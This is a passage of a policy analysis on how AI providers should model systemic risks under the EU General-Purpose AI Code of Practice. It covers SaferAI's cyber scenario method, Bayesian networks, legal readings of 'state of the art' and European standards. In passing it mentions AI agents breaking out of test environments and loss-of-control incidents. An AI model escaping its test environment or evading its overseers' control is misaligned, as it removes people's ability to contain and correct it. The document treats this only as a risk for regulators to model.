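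In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected harm than attackers without it. The estimated risk fell in the other two, which were espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead or hinder attackers. But the researchers attribute part of the fall to the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. This effect would have been hard to spot without the written ranges.

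For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the simulated experts' most likely figure for annual losses with AI is about $103 million, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from this figure doesn't show how much AI adds, because the baseline is a simple product and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. A provider with a result like this could not show that annual losses would stay under a limit of, say, $500 million. The researchers found that the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so better data on one of them would leave much of it in place. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

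A provider that adopted the method would have to adapt it. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model's abilities, so a provider that relied on its safeguards would need to add the chance that attackers get past them and justify the figure. It would also need tests that its latest AI model can't yet pass, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Some inputs have no suitable test. For example, the researchers linked success in ransom negotiations to a set of hacking puzzles, partly because some of the puzzles involve cryptography.

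The method also estimates average losses, and Murray and colleagues expect it to understate risks that consist mainly of rare catastrophes, which they would model separately. This is a serious gap because the duty covers biological weapons and loss of control.

### Bayesian networks

In the cyber models, the experts estimate each step assuming that the attackers have completed the previous one, which avoids the main error in the port example. But the models don't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even though more criminals would presumably try an attack if it became easier.

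A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The cyber models use a simple Bayesian network to combine their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) makes a Bayesian network the main part of its method.

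In the port example, the provider could add the gang's skill as a cause, with an arrow to each of the three steps. The network would then produce the correct figure of €314 million. The provider could also update the network with new evidence. The probability that a gang is skilled starts at 50% and rises to 75% once the gang has broken in.

Jackson and colleagues describe this method as a way to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. The network includes defences as well as attacks, whereas the nine cyber models leave out how defenders might react. The method therefore suits a provider that has to compare a risk with a limit and explain how its safeguards affect that risk.

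The extra links make the probability tables grow quickly. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these with little data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other over time.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with wide bands

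Both of these methods need someone to think of the threat first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead. Assessors review its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how each of these, alone or in combination, could lead to harm, whether through the system's skill or its incompetence. They then trace the pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

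This gives a provider a better chance of finding a risk that has no precedent. But it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, according to Murray and colleagues.

The method estimates a scenario's likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI system has the capability, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Assessors choose from bands that span orders of magnitude, so they don't need to give a precise figure. A ten-level matrix then combines the likelihood with a severity that ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. Assessors also record their assumptions and how uncertain they are.

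Where there is little data, bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures. They also fit the Code, which accepts a matrix as a format for risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register as a precedent, since it uses a matrix to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. But bands are coarse, so they can hide whether a risk exceeds a limit. If one band ran from €100 million to €1 billion, it would include €160 million, €224 million and €300 million, and the port example would no longer show whether the risk was above or below €200 million. A provider that estimates in bands therefore has to set its limits in bands too.

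### Problems that none of the methods has solved

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, or on which type of model suits which risk. Jackson and two of the co-authors, Murray and Wisakanto, developed the methods above, so they have an interest in promoting risk modelling. This makes their account of its weaknesses more convincing than their case for using it.

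One weakness is that a provider can model only some of the ways a risk might materialise, so its estimate of the total risk is better read as a minimum. A minimum is good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but it cannot show that the whole risk is below the limit.

Coverage is probably worst outside cybersecurity. According to the workshop paper, there is no known equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, although the Code requires signatories to model all of them. Murray and colleagues believe their method would work for these risks, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control also has no baseline, because the risk does not exist without AI.

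Correlated inputs are a problem for risk models in every field. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several inputs are likely to rise together. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Accounting for correlations is laborious, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs that might be correlated and 10 inputs form 45. Each correlation must also be estimated, and a poor estimate can do more harm than leaving the correlation out. The workshop paper gives this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

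The hardest problem is validation. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Experiments can test some steps in a chain of events that ends in disaster, but not the whole chain. For instance, researchers can give novices a hacking task with and without an AI model's help and compare the results with the experts' estimates.

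Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. If the result barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. If different groups of experts agree on which inputs matter most, the model is at least coherent. Neither finding shows that the model is correct, because varying a model's inputs can't reveal a route to harm that the model leaves out.

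The paper also recommends keeping track of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the level of confidence in it. For the port example, part of such a record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 attempts a year | Reports from police and insurers | Low | A new gang starts attacking ports |
| The AI model gives no help with breaking in | Tests of the previous version | Medium | A new version does better |
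| Half of the gangs that break in can reach the crane controls | Inspections of a few ports | Medium | An attacker gets through unusually fast |

The last column matters because a risk model can go out of date within months. Most of the workshop's participants thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, should prompt an update, and that a fixed timetable was not enough. With a record like this, a provider can see which parts of its risk model a new event affects, and a reviewer can see whether the provider has responded.

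A provider can also check its conclusions by building more than one model. Two models with different structures may produce very different totals but the same result for which safeguard would reduce the harm most. The provider can then be more confident about the safeguard, though not about the total. If the models also produce different results for the safeguard, the provider knows that its conclusion depends on how it built the model.

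### The objection to numbers

Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worth building with the data now available. Where evidence is sparse, a more elaborate model can give a false sense of accuracy while its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The cyber results, with their 200-fold range and the large gap between human and simulated experts, support this concern. Numbers also make it easier to mislead readers. The provider in the port example could choose inputs that give €160 million and leave out the ranges, and a busy reader might mistake the result for a measurement.

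Jackson and colleagues reply that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because the work reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps on which an attack depends. Murray and colleagues make the same point, but they also defend using numbers. They argue that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of a tenfold increase will look doubtful if losses stay flat the following year.

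The first reply is stronger. Even without figures, the port table would show that the provider expects more attempts and assumes no help with breaking in, and a reviewer could challenge both. Checking a prediction against later losses is difficult because defences, criminals and AI models all change in the meantime, and for a catastrophe the check would come too late.

Unlike verbal estimates, even rough numbers can show how far an assumption can change before the risk passes a limit. The provider in the port example needed them to find the threshold of 100 attempts. Numbers are useful for this only if the provider also shows the steps and the ranges. A reviewer can do more with an estimate of "unlikely" whose steps and assumptions are shown than with a figure of 3% alone.

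## How experts and the AI Office could determine the state of the art

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to go beyond the methods that providers already accept as best, so providers can't decide among themselves which risk modelling methods are good enough. The Code doesn't specify who can. Outside experts are the obvious candidates, but they haven't agreed on a method. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), rapid technological change has left the whole field of managing risks from the most capable AI systems without a stable scientific consensus.

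### A proposal to rely on the expert community

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for settling such disagreements. The memo has 17 authors and comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and The Future Society, a think tank.

Under the Code's definitions, best practice depends on what providers accept. If the state of the art did too, it could never go beyond best practice, so someone other than the providers has to confirm that a method belongs to it. Eder and colleagues give this role to the wider expert community, including academics, civil society groups and independent specialists. They call the state of the art a "process-driven concept", meaning that a method becomes part of it through scientific scrutiny. Anyone, including a provider,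 can propose a method, but the claim that it is an advance needs support, such as peer review, reproduction of the results by an independent team, or a structured survey of expert judgement.

The first half of this argument follows from the Code, but the second half goes further, because the Code's definition doesn't require outsiders to have checked a method. A provider with an excellent in-house team could be at the forefront without anyone else having seen its work. Under the memo's approach, its method would count as state of the art only once others could scrutinise it. This is a sensible rule of evidence for a regulator, because the AI Office can't compare methods it has never seen. But a provider could fairly object that promising to use a good method doesn't oblige it to persuade academics that the method is good.

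The memo sets out a three-step process. The first step is to monitor current practice for gaps, such as a new risk that existing methods miss. Researchers, providers or anyone else can then develop a measure to fill the gap and share the evidence with the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses the measure, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art.

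Suppose the Office noticed that no provider's loss-of-control model included an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, as agents did in 2026. A university group might publish a method for modelling such escapes, and a second group might repeat the analysis. If the Office accepted the method, signatories would have to use it or show that theirs was at least as good.

The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) lists five recommendations. The Office would issue guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness, open secure channels for submitting evidence, let the Panel give opinions on contested claims, and regularly consult existing expert networks. It would also keep a register of measures that currently count as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

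In the last round of drafting, the AI Office lost the power to confirm methods. A register would restore some of that power. It would carry the most weight if the Office issued it as guidance on the Act, because signatories have agreed to follow such guidance when interpreting the Code. A provider could still challenge an entry by showing that the evidence for it was poor.

### Trying the criteria on the six-step method

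Eder and colleagues draw on precedents in EU law to propose three criteria for a state-of-the-art measure: availability, proportionality and verifiability. SaferAI's six-step scenario method is a good test of these criteria because its inputs, costs and results are public.

A measure is available if providers can feasibly adopt it, not merely aspire to it. The six-step method is available for cyber offence, since researchers outside the large AI companies have already carried it out. Whether it is available for biological weapons is arguable, because nobody has tested it in depth there. It is not available for loss of control, because the third step requires estimating a baseline and none exists.

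Even for cyber offence, there could be too few experts. To have nine human experts for each of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, a provider would need 81 part-time commitments, and a dozen providers would need 972. Most providers would have to use simulated experts, as SaferAI did, unless they modelled far fewer scenarios or shared their experts' estimates.

A proportionate measure should offer the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden, and the memo accepts a heavier burden where a risk is high or uncertain. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what proportionality involves for tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a requirement must be suitable for its aim. It must also be necessary, so that no lighter option works equally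 well, and balanced, so that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

They apply this to three tests of whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, directs the model to the relevant code, so failure is reassuring, but success doesn't show much about whether the model could find the flaws unaided. BountyBench is closer to a professional's work, and CyberGym covers more flaws but appears to cost the most. All three pass the necessity test because each is the least burdensome way of reaching some level of effectiveness. The regulator still has to decide how effective the test for a particular risk needs to be.

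Risk modelling methods probably compare in the same way. A table of steps and assumptions costs little, a matrix of wide bands costs more, and the six-step method, with its panels of experts, costs the most. If each method is the cheapest way to learn a certain amount about a risk, each is proportionate in some cases, and the state of the art is a group of methods. The AI Office would then struggle to require any particular one.

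Nobody can yet validate risk models, so their effectiveness is also much harder to compare than that of tests. Even for tests, Mougan and colleagues describe the comparison as an open research problem. It is therefore debatable whether the full six-step method is worth its cost.

They propose starting with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This approach would also suit risk modelling. A provider could begin with a table of steps, and stop if one barrier holds under every plausible assumption. If the conclusion depends on an uncertain assumption, as it did in the port example, the provider would then seek expert estimates.

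The last criterion, verifiability, means that people other than providers can check the claims about a measure. This requires transparent documentation and, where the measure involves empirical testing, reproducible results. The six-step method easily meets the documentation requirement, because readers can trace each input to its source and replace it. Its results are harder to reproduce, as the gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts suggests. The memo requires reproducibility only of empirical tests, which may not include expert judgement. Even so, a reviewer who got a tenfold different answer from a second panel would have good reason to distrust the first.

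If the AI Office applied the memo's criteria, it would have a stronger case for registering the method's simpler features than for registering the complete method. For any of the four specified systemic risks, a provider can write out the steps, give the evidence for each input and state how uncertain it is, and an outsider can check all of that. The baseline from past data and the panel of nine experts are much harder to justify as general requirements.

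### How the law has read similar phrases

Courts and regulators in Europe have interpreted phrases like "state of the art" for decades, and their interpretations differ considerably. The Code has its own definition, so none of these interpretations decides what the phrase means there, but a provider or the Commission could cite them to support an argument.

In its 1978 Kalkar decision on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor, the German Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of technical requirement in German statutes. The lowest, the generally recognised rules of technology, follows the majority view among practitioners. An authority can identify that view fairly easily, but the rules lag behind new developments. The middle level is *Stand der Technik*, usually translated as "state of the art". At this level a method doesn't need general recognition, so the authority has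 to enter into disputes between technical experts. The highest level, the state of science and technology, applied to nuclear reactors. It requires the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, and if these aren't yet technically feasible, the authority can't grant the licence.

The Code's "best practice" resembles the lowest German level, and its "state of the art" is closest to the middle one. The Commission could try to push "state of the art" towards the highest level, because the Code's definition of the term mentions research. The memo's availability criterion would prevent this, since it excludes measures that providers can't yet carry out.

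Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is more lenient than Measure 3.3, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods. Under Article 32, organisations only have to take the state of the art into account, together with cost and risk, when they choose security measures. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, interpreted the same phrase in its guidelines on Article 25 to mean technological progress available on the market. Guidance from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, and the EU's cybersecurity agency places the state of the art between the other two Kalkar levels. The classification of a security measure depends on how widely experts recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice.

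In 1997, in case C-300/95, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted a defence in product liability law. A producer could escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on sale. The court held that the state of knowledge means the most advanced knowledge, whatever the usual practice in the industry, provided it was accessible at the time. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's Advocate General described a study published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could hardly be expected to know.

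That case was about knowledge of a danger, so it helps the AI Office more with the content of a risk model than with the method. If an international journal has described a route to a biological attack, a provider can't easily excuse leaving it out by saying that its competitors do too. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, similarly treats knowledge of the sources of risk as part of the state of the art, but labels some of the measures against them experimental.

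The same catalogue reproduces the definition of the state of the art from the Commission's request for European AI standards. Under that definition, the state of the art is based on consolidated findings and accepted good practice, and need not include experimental research. This is the best precedent for a provider that wants to ignore a new method, because the Commission wrote it and it concerns AI. The Commission could answer that the Code deliberately departs from this definition by placing the state of the art beyond what providers accept.

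| Legal text | What it refers to | A published method that few providers use |
|---|---|---|
| German "generally recognised rules" | The majority view of practitioners | Does not count |
| German "state of the art" | Advanced methods that are suitable in practice | Counts if there is good evidence that it works |
| German "state of science and technology" | The latest scientific knowledge | Counts if the science shows that it is necessary |
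| GDPR, Article 32 | Available technology, weighed against cost and risk | The organisation must consider it but can reject it with reasons |
| Product liability, C-300/95 | The most advanced accessible knowledge | Counts, if the case extends to methods |
| Commission's request for AI standards | Consolidated findings and accepted good practice | Probably does not count yet |

There is a reasonable case that the six-step method would meet the German middle level, though most of the evidence that it works comes from its developers. The case would be considerably stronger if an independent team repeated one of the nine models.

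### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has started to clarify some of the Code's open terms, beginning with those in other sections. It held a workshop on what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In October 2026 its parent directorate published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), on who inside a provider should be responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a checklist.

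A similar report on Measure 3.3 would be feasible, because the nuclear industry has used fault trees and event trees for half a century and offers plenty to compare with. Its legal weight is less certain. The report on Commitment 8 answers a research question and makes recommendations, and a provider could argue that it isn't the AI Office guidance that signatories agreed to follow when interpreting the Code.

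The Signatory Taskforce gives the Office a less formal way to tell providers what it expects. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains that members can comment on guidance documents and discuss research relevant to compliance. The Office convenes the group at least once a year and publishes high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

"Marginal-risk" clauses deal with cases where a provider considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the Office told signatories that these clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office could state its view of risk modelling in the same way. CADE's account of the meeting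 mentions monitoring AI models after release, but not risk modelling.

The Scientific Panel could supply the independent judgement that Eder and colleagues want. Its members, most of them academics, have served since June 2026. They helped to write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, including about what the companies changed in their risk assessments afterwards. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November 2026 the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and on the main categories of risk. Risk modelling was not a separate item, but it could come up under each risk, and members can propose their own topics.

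An opinion from the Panel on a contested method would carry more authority than the Office's view alone, but the Panel is not completely separate from the Office. The European Commission explains that, under the rules that set up the Panel, the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the Panel's secretariat, which appoints rapporteurs together with the chair.

The experts also have stakes in the outcome. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, whom the University of Cambridge lists as a Panel member, co-wrote the memo and led the paper on probabilistic risk assessment with wide bands. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work on the six-step method, co-wrote the article on proportionality with AI Office staff. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the people who build risk models are often the best judges of them. But a provider whose method was judged worse than one of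 these experts' methods would have grounds to ask for a different rapporteur. The Commission publishes Panel members' declarations of interest, which makes such conflicts easier to spot.

The Office has also paid for its own risk models. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the value of the tender at €9 million. Five of its six lots cover the four specified systemic risks and a broader category of sociotechnical risks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes workshops at which contractors and the AI Office produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds for each risk. Contractors must also create a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments that use the resulting evaluations.

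FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the project will last three years and that its partners include SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the Office prepare the Code, will develop an approach to modelling sociotechnical risks.

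These models could help the Office review providers' work. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If the Office had its own risk model of a biological attack, it could compare each provider's work with that. A reviewer could see that a provider had left out a pathway, or had assumed a much lower chance of success at one step than the Office's model does, and ask why.

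The difference alone wouldn't show that the provider was wrong. Commission funding doesn't make a method state of the art, so the contractors' models would have to meet the same criteria as anyone else's. The tender notice also specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. There are good reasons to keep a detailed model of a biological attack private too, but a reviewer would then be comparing providers' work with a model the providers had never seen.

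### The objection to a moving benchmark

Providers could reasonably object that this is unfair, because they have promised to meet a standard that keeps changing and nobody has told them what it currently requires. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) made a similar complaint before the Code existed. It criticised the phrase "state of the art" in the draft Act as vague to the point of being circular, and argued that regulated companies needed more certainty about when they had done enough.

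The weaker part of the objection is that the standard moves. A fixed list of methods from July 2025 would have left out the six-step method, which appeared a few months later, and would now be holding back providers that want to do better. Similarly, the German court accepted open terms in nuclear law because detailed fixed rules would have stopped safety requirements from keeping up with knowledge. Signatories also chose to accept the moving standard, and they employ some of the people best able to follow it. They also benefit from the vagueness, because they can pick any method they can defend.

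The complaint that the benchmark is unpublished is harder to answer. A provider that follows the research literature still can't tell which of several competing methods the AI Office considers good enough. Announcing the answer in the Taskforce would help only signatories, while Meta and the researchers who develop new methods would have to rely on brief summaries. The Future Society makes a similar argument for a public register. A fair register would also give each entry a start date that left providers enough time to adopt the method. Where the details were dangerous, the Office could publish the features it expects in a risk model and keep the attack pathways confidential.

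Publishing the benchmark would also create problems. Providers might do only what the register lists. Once they all accepted a listed method, it would count only as best practice, and the register would need a more advanced one. If the Office fell behind with updates, which is likely with its present staff, a provider could use an outdated entry as a defence. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* similarly points out that it's unclear whether technical standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it.

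How unfair the benchmark is depends on what the Office does with it. A provider would have a strong complaint if the Commission penalised it for not using a method that was published a month before its Model Report, or for departing from a risk model that only the Commission had seen. Its complaint would be much weaker if a reviewer asked why it had assumed that a ransomware group could not hire an expert, because it could answer without knowing which method the Office prefers.

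## What European standards could fix

A European standard would address the complaint about an unpublished benchmark, because providers could read what a risk model must contain before building one. The Commission has not yet asked for such a standard for general-purpose models. The closest document is a draft on risk management for high-risk AI systems, and only part of it would apply to general-purpose models.

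### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, and their members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, experts from industry, society and academia join JTC 21 through their national bodies.

The Commission first requests a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover. JTC 21 then writes a draft and submits it to an enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and comment. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip it for delayed AI standards if the enquiry is positive, and to deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The standard has special legal effect only once the Commission has assessed the finished text, found it satisfactory and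 cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described how it will assess the standards. AI Office staff will use a checklist, with help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Commission says requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials did a trial assessment of all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail.

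The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once it is cited. The judgment also requires the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. A provider could therefore ask a court what a clause on sensitivity analysis means, and a researcher could ask the Commission for the text. Drafts don't have this status, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of the draft risk management standard from €173.40.

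### What a standard would change for signatories

A signatory can use the Code today to show that it complies, but only a cited standard would give it a presumption of conformity, which the authorities would have to rebut. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that with this presumption the provider must still comply with the law, but no longer has to defend its own approach in detail.

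A standard could require providers to record their assumptions and run a sensitivity analysis on the doubtful ones. Following the standard would be voluntary, so the AI Office could not order providers to do this. But leaving out the analysis would become much harder to defend, because a provider would have to explain why its own approach was adequate. If a provider had done the analysis for the hospital attack and still concluded that the harm was unlikely, it would have strong support for that conclusion.

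If the standard were weak, the presumption of conformity would also protect providers with poor risk modelling. If a provider could meet the standard with a few paragraphs of prose, the Office would be worse off than it is under the Code.

A standard could also replace the Code, since Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes only until a harmonised standard is published. At least for the duties the standard covered, signatories might then have to follow it or show that their work is an adequate alternative. If the standard required only established practice, they could meet the legal duty by doing less than they had promised in Measure 3.3.

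### What the Commission has requested

The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025. Both versions concern high-risk AI systems and cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, confirms that the Commission has made no request for general-purpose models.

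Article 40 of the Act seems to allow this. It requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for the duties of general-purpose model providers only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

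Even the high-risk standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the quality management standard in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, entered enquiry in May 2026 as a 71-page draft. Germany's public consultation on it closed on 11 November, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

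### What the existing texts require of a risk model

The draft follows the tradition of product safety. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the acceptable level itself. It has clauses on identifying hazards and risk scenarios, estimating risks, testing, and keeping a risk management file. Its definition of severity doesn't imply a number, so it is as flexible as the Code on this point.

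None of the draft's headings mentions sensitivity analysis, uncertainty or how to choose a technique. Any rules on these would have to fit mainly into the clause on risk estimation, which is about two pages long. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular AI system, so a separate standard on modelling systemic risks would not conflict with the draft.

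Two international standards contain more on method. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management and, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes, relies on definitions from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. IEC 31010 is a guide to risk assessment techniques. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) draws on ISO/IEC 23894 and IEC 31010 to break the Act's risk management duty into tasks, because the European standard isn't finished.

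| | prEN 18228 (draft) | ISO/IEC 23894 | IEC 31010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Requirements for providers of AI systems | Guidance | Guidance |
| Choice of technique | No separate clause | Follows ISO 31000, which allows words, numbers or both, depending on the purpose | Describes many techniques, including fault trees and Bayesian networks, and how to choose between them |
| Assumptions | A file of risk management records | Follows ISO 31000, under which analysts should document them | Analysts should make them explicit |
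| Uncertainty and sensitivity | No separate clause | Follows ISO 31000, which lists sensitivity and confidence among the factors to consider | Both are part of reviewing an analysis |

The AI Office could already cite the last column to object to a method without a sensitivity analysis, because IEC 31010 shows that such analysis is ordinary in other industries' risk assessments. A provider could object that the guidance is voluntary and was not written for AI. Those are reasons not to apply it mechanically, but they don't justify checking AI models less than machinery.

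However, JTC 21 cannot simply adopt the international texts. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A provider could manage the first kind of risk well by insuring itself against lawsuits. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard defines "risk" differently from the Act.

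### How much would carry over to systemic risk

The draft European standard traces a chain from a hazard through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation to harm. The hospital attack fits this chain well. The hazard is the AI model's ability to find flaws in software, and in the risk scenario a gang uses that ability to break into the hospital's computers. The hazardous situation is that patients depend on computers that no longer work, and the harm is an injury from delayed treatment. Under the draft, cyber threats can be hazards and foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so the standard can cover deliberate attacks.

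The draft fits the port attack less well, because it counts damage to property or critical infrastructure as harm only when that damage can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights. A provider could argue that most of the €160 million in expected losses falls outside this definition, although a lawyer might reply that the right to property is a fundamental right. The draft's definition of risk also omits the Act's condition that a systemic risk can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

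The process also begins with the AI system's intended purpose, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because, unlike a hiring tool, it has thousands of possible uses. For systemic risks, it would make more sense to start from the model's capabilities and the people who might exploit them.

The draft also defines the state of the art almost exactly as the Commission's request for AI standards does. A systemic-risk standard that copied this definition would require little more than what the Code calls best practice.

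*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) shows what an adaptation might look like. It starts from ISO/IEC 23894 and a similar framework from the US standards agency NIST, and adds sources of severe harm such as help with weapons, manipulation, loss of control and failures that occur in many applications at once. It also advises developers to keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure. JTC 21 could reuse most of its draft's rules on records, staff competence and review, but it would need to add similar material on harms.

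### A usable clause on risk modelling

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general AI standards specify processes and evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. The same division would suit systemic risks. One clause could cover how to document any risk model, and each specified risk could have its own annex. The annex on cyber offence could be written first, because that field already has a public catalogue of attack methods.

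For the port example, the general clause might work like this:

| What the clause would require | What the provider would record | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Every step from the AI model's capability to the harm | Breaking in, reaching the crane controls, keeping them down | Table, diagram or Bayesian network |
| Reasons for the chosen technique | Why it multiplied average chances, although skilled gangs do better at every step | The technique |
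| Each important assumption, with evidence and confidence | The AI model gives no help with breaking in, based on tests of an earlier version | The format |
| The effect of varying doubtful assumptions | The verdict changes at 100 attempts a year | Words or numbers |
| A challenge by someone outside the modelling team | A reviewer's doubts about the number of attempts, and the reply | In-house or external reviewer |
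| Events that will trigger an update | A new version of the AI model helps with breaking in | The timetable |

The row on varying assumptions would add the most to what the Code already requires. It could read: "The provider shall identify the assumptions that could change its conclusion, vary each over a range supported by recorded evidence, and report the result." In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A provider that describes risk in words rather than numbers could still comply, for example by explaining whether the hospital attack remains unlikely if the gang hires an expert.

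A clause this open might not pass the Commission's checklist, because an assessor could object that "supported by recorded evidence" leaves too much room for arbitrary choices. The drafters could answer with examples of acceptable evidence, such as police records or the spread of several experts' estimates. They should not prescribe a width for the ranges, because a width that suits ransomware would be meaningless for loss of control.

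Standards should also define reproducibility carefully. For AI tests, Bisconti and Galisai suggest it should mean that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, without requiring identical outputs. For risk models, this could mean that two teams with the same evidence should identify the same decisive assumptions, even if their total risk estimates differ. A rule that required matching totals would exclude SaferAI's six-step method.

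The clause should not require numerical estimates, a minimum number of experts or a particular formula. Nobody has yet validated a model of an AI catastrophe, so there is no good basis for requiring any of these.

### Rules the Commission could write itself

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback. As adopted in 2024, the article gives these rules the same presumption of conformity as a standard, and a provider that departs from them has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. But the Commission can adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for example because the standardisation bodies refused it or missed the deadline. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it can't yet adopt common specifications for risk modelling.

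The Commission also seems reluctant to adopt common specifications where it might be able to. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any for high-risk systems, despite the delays, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

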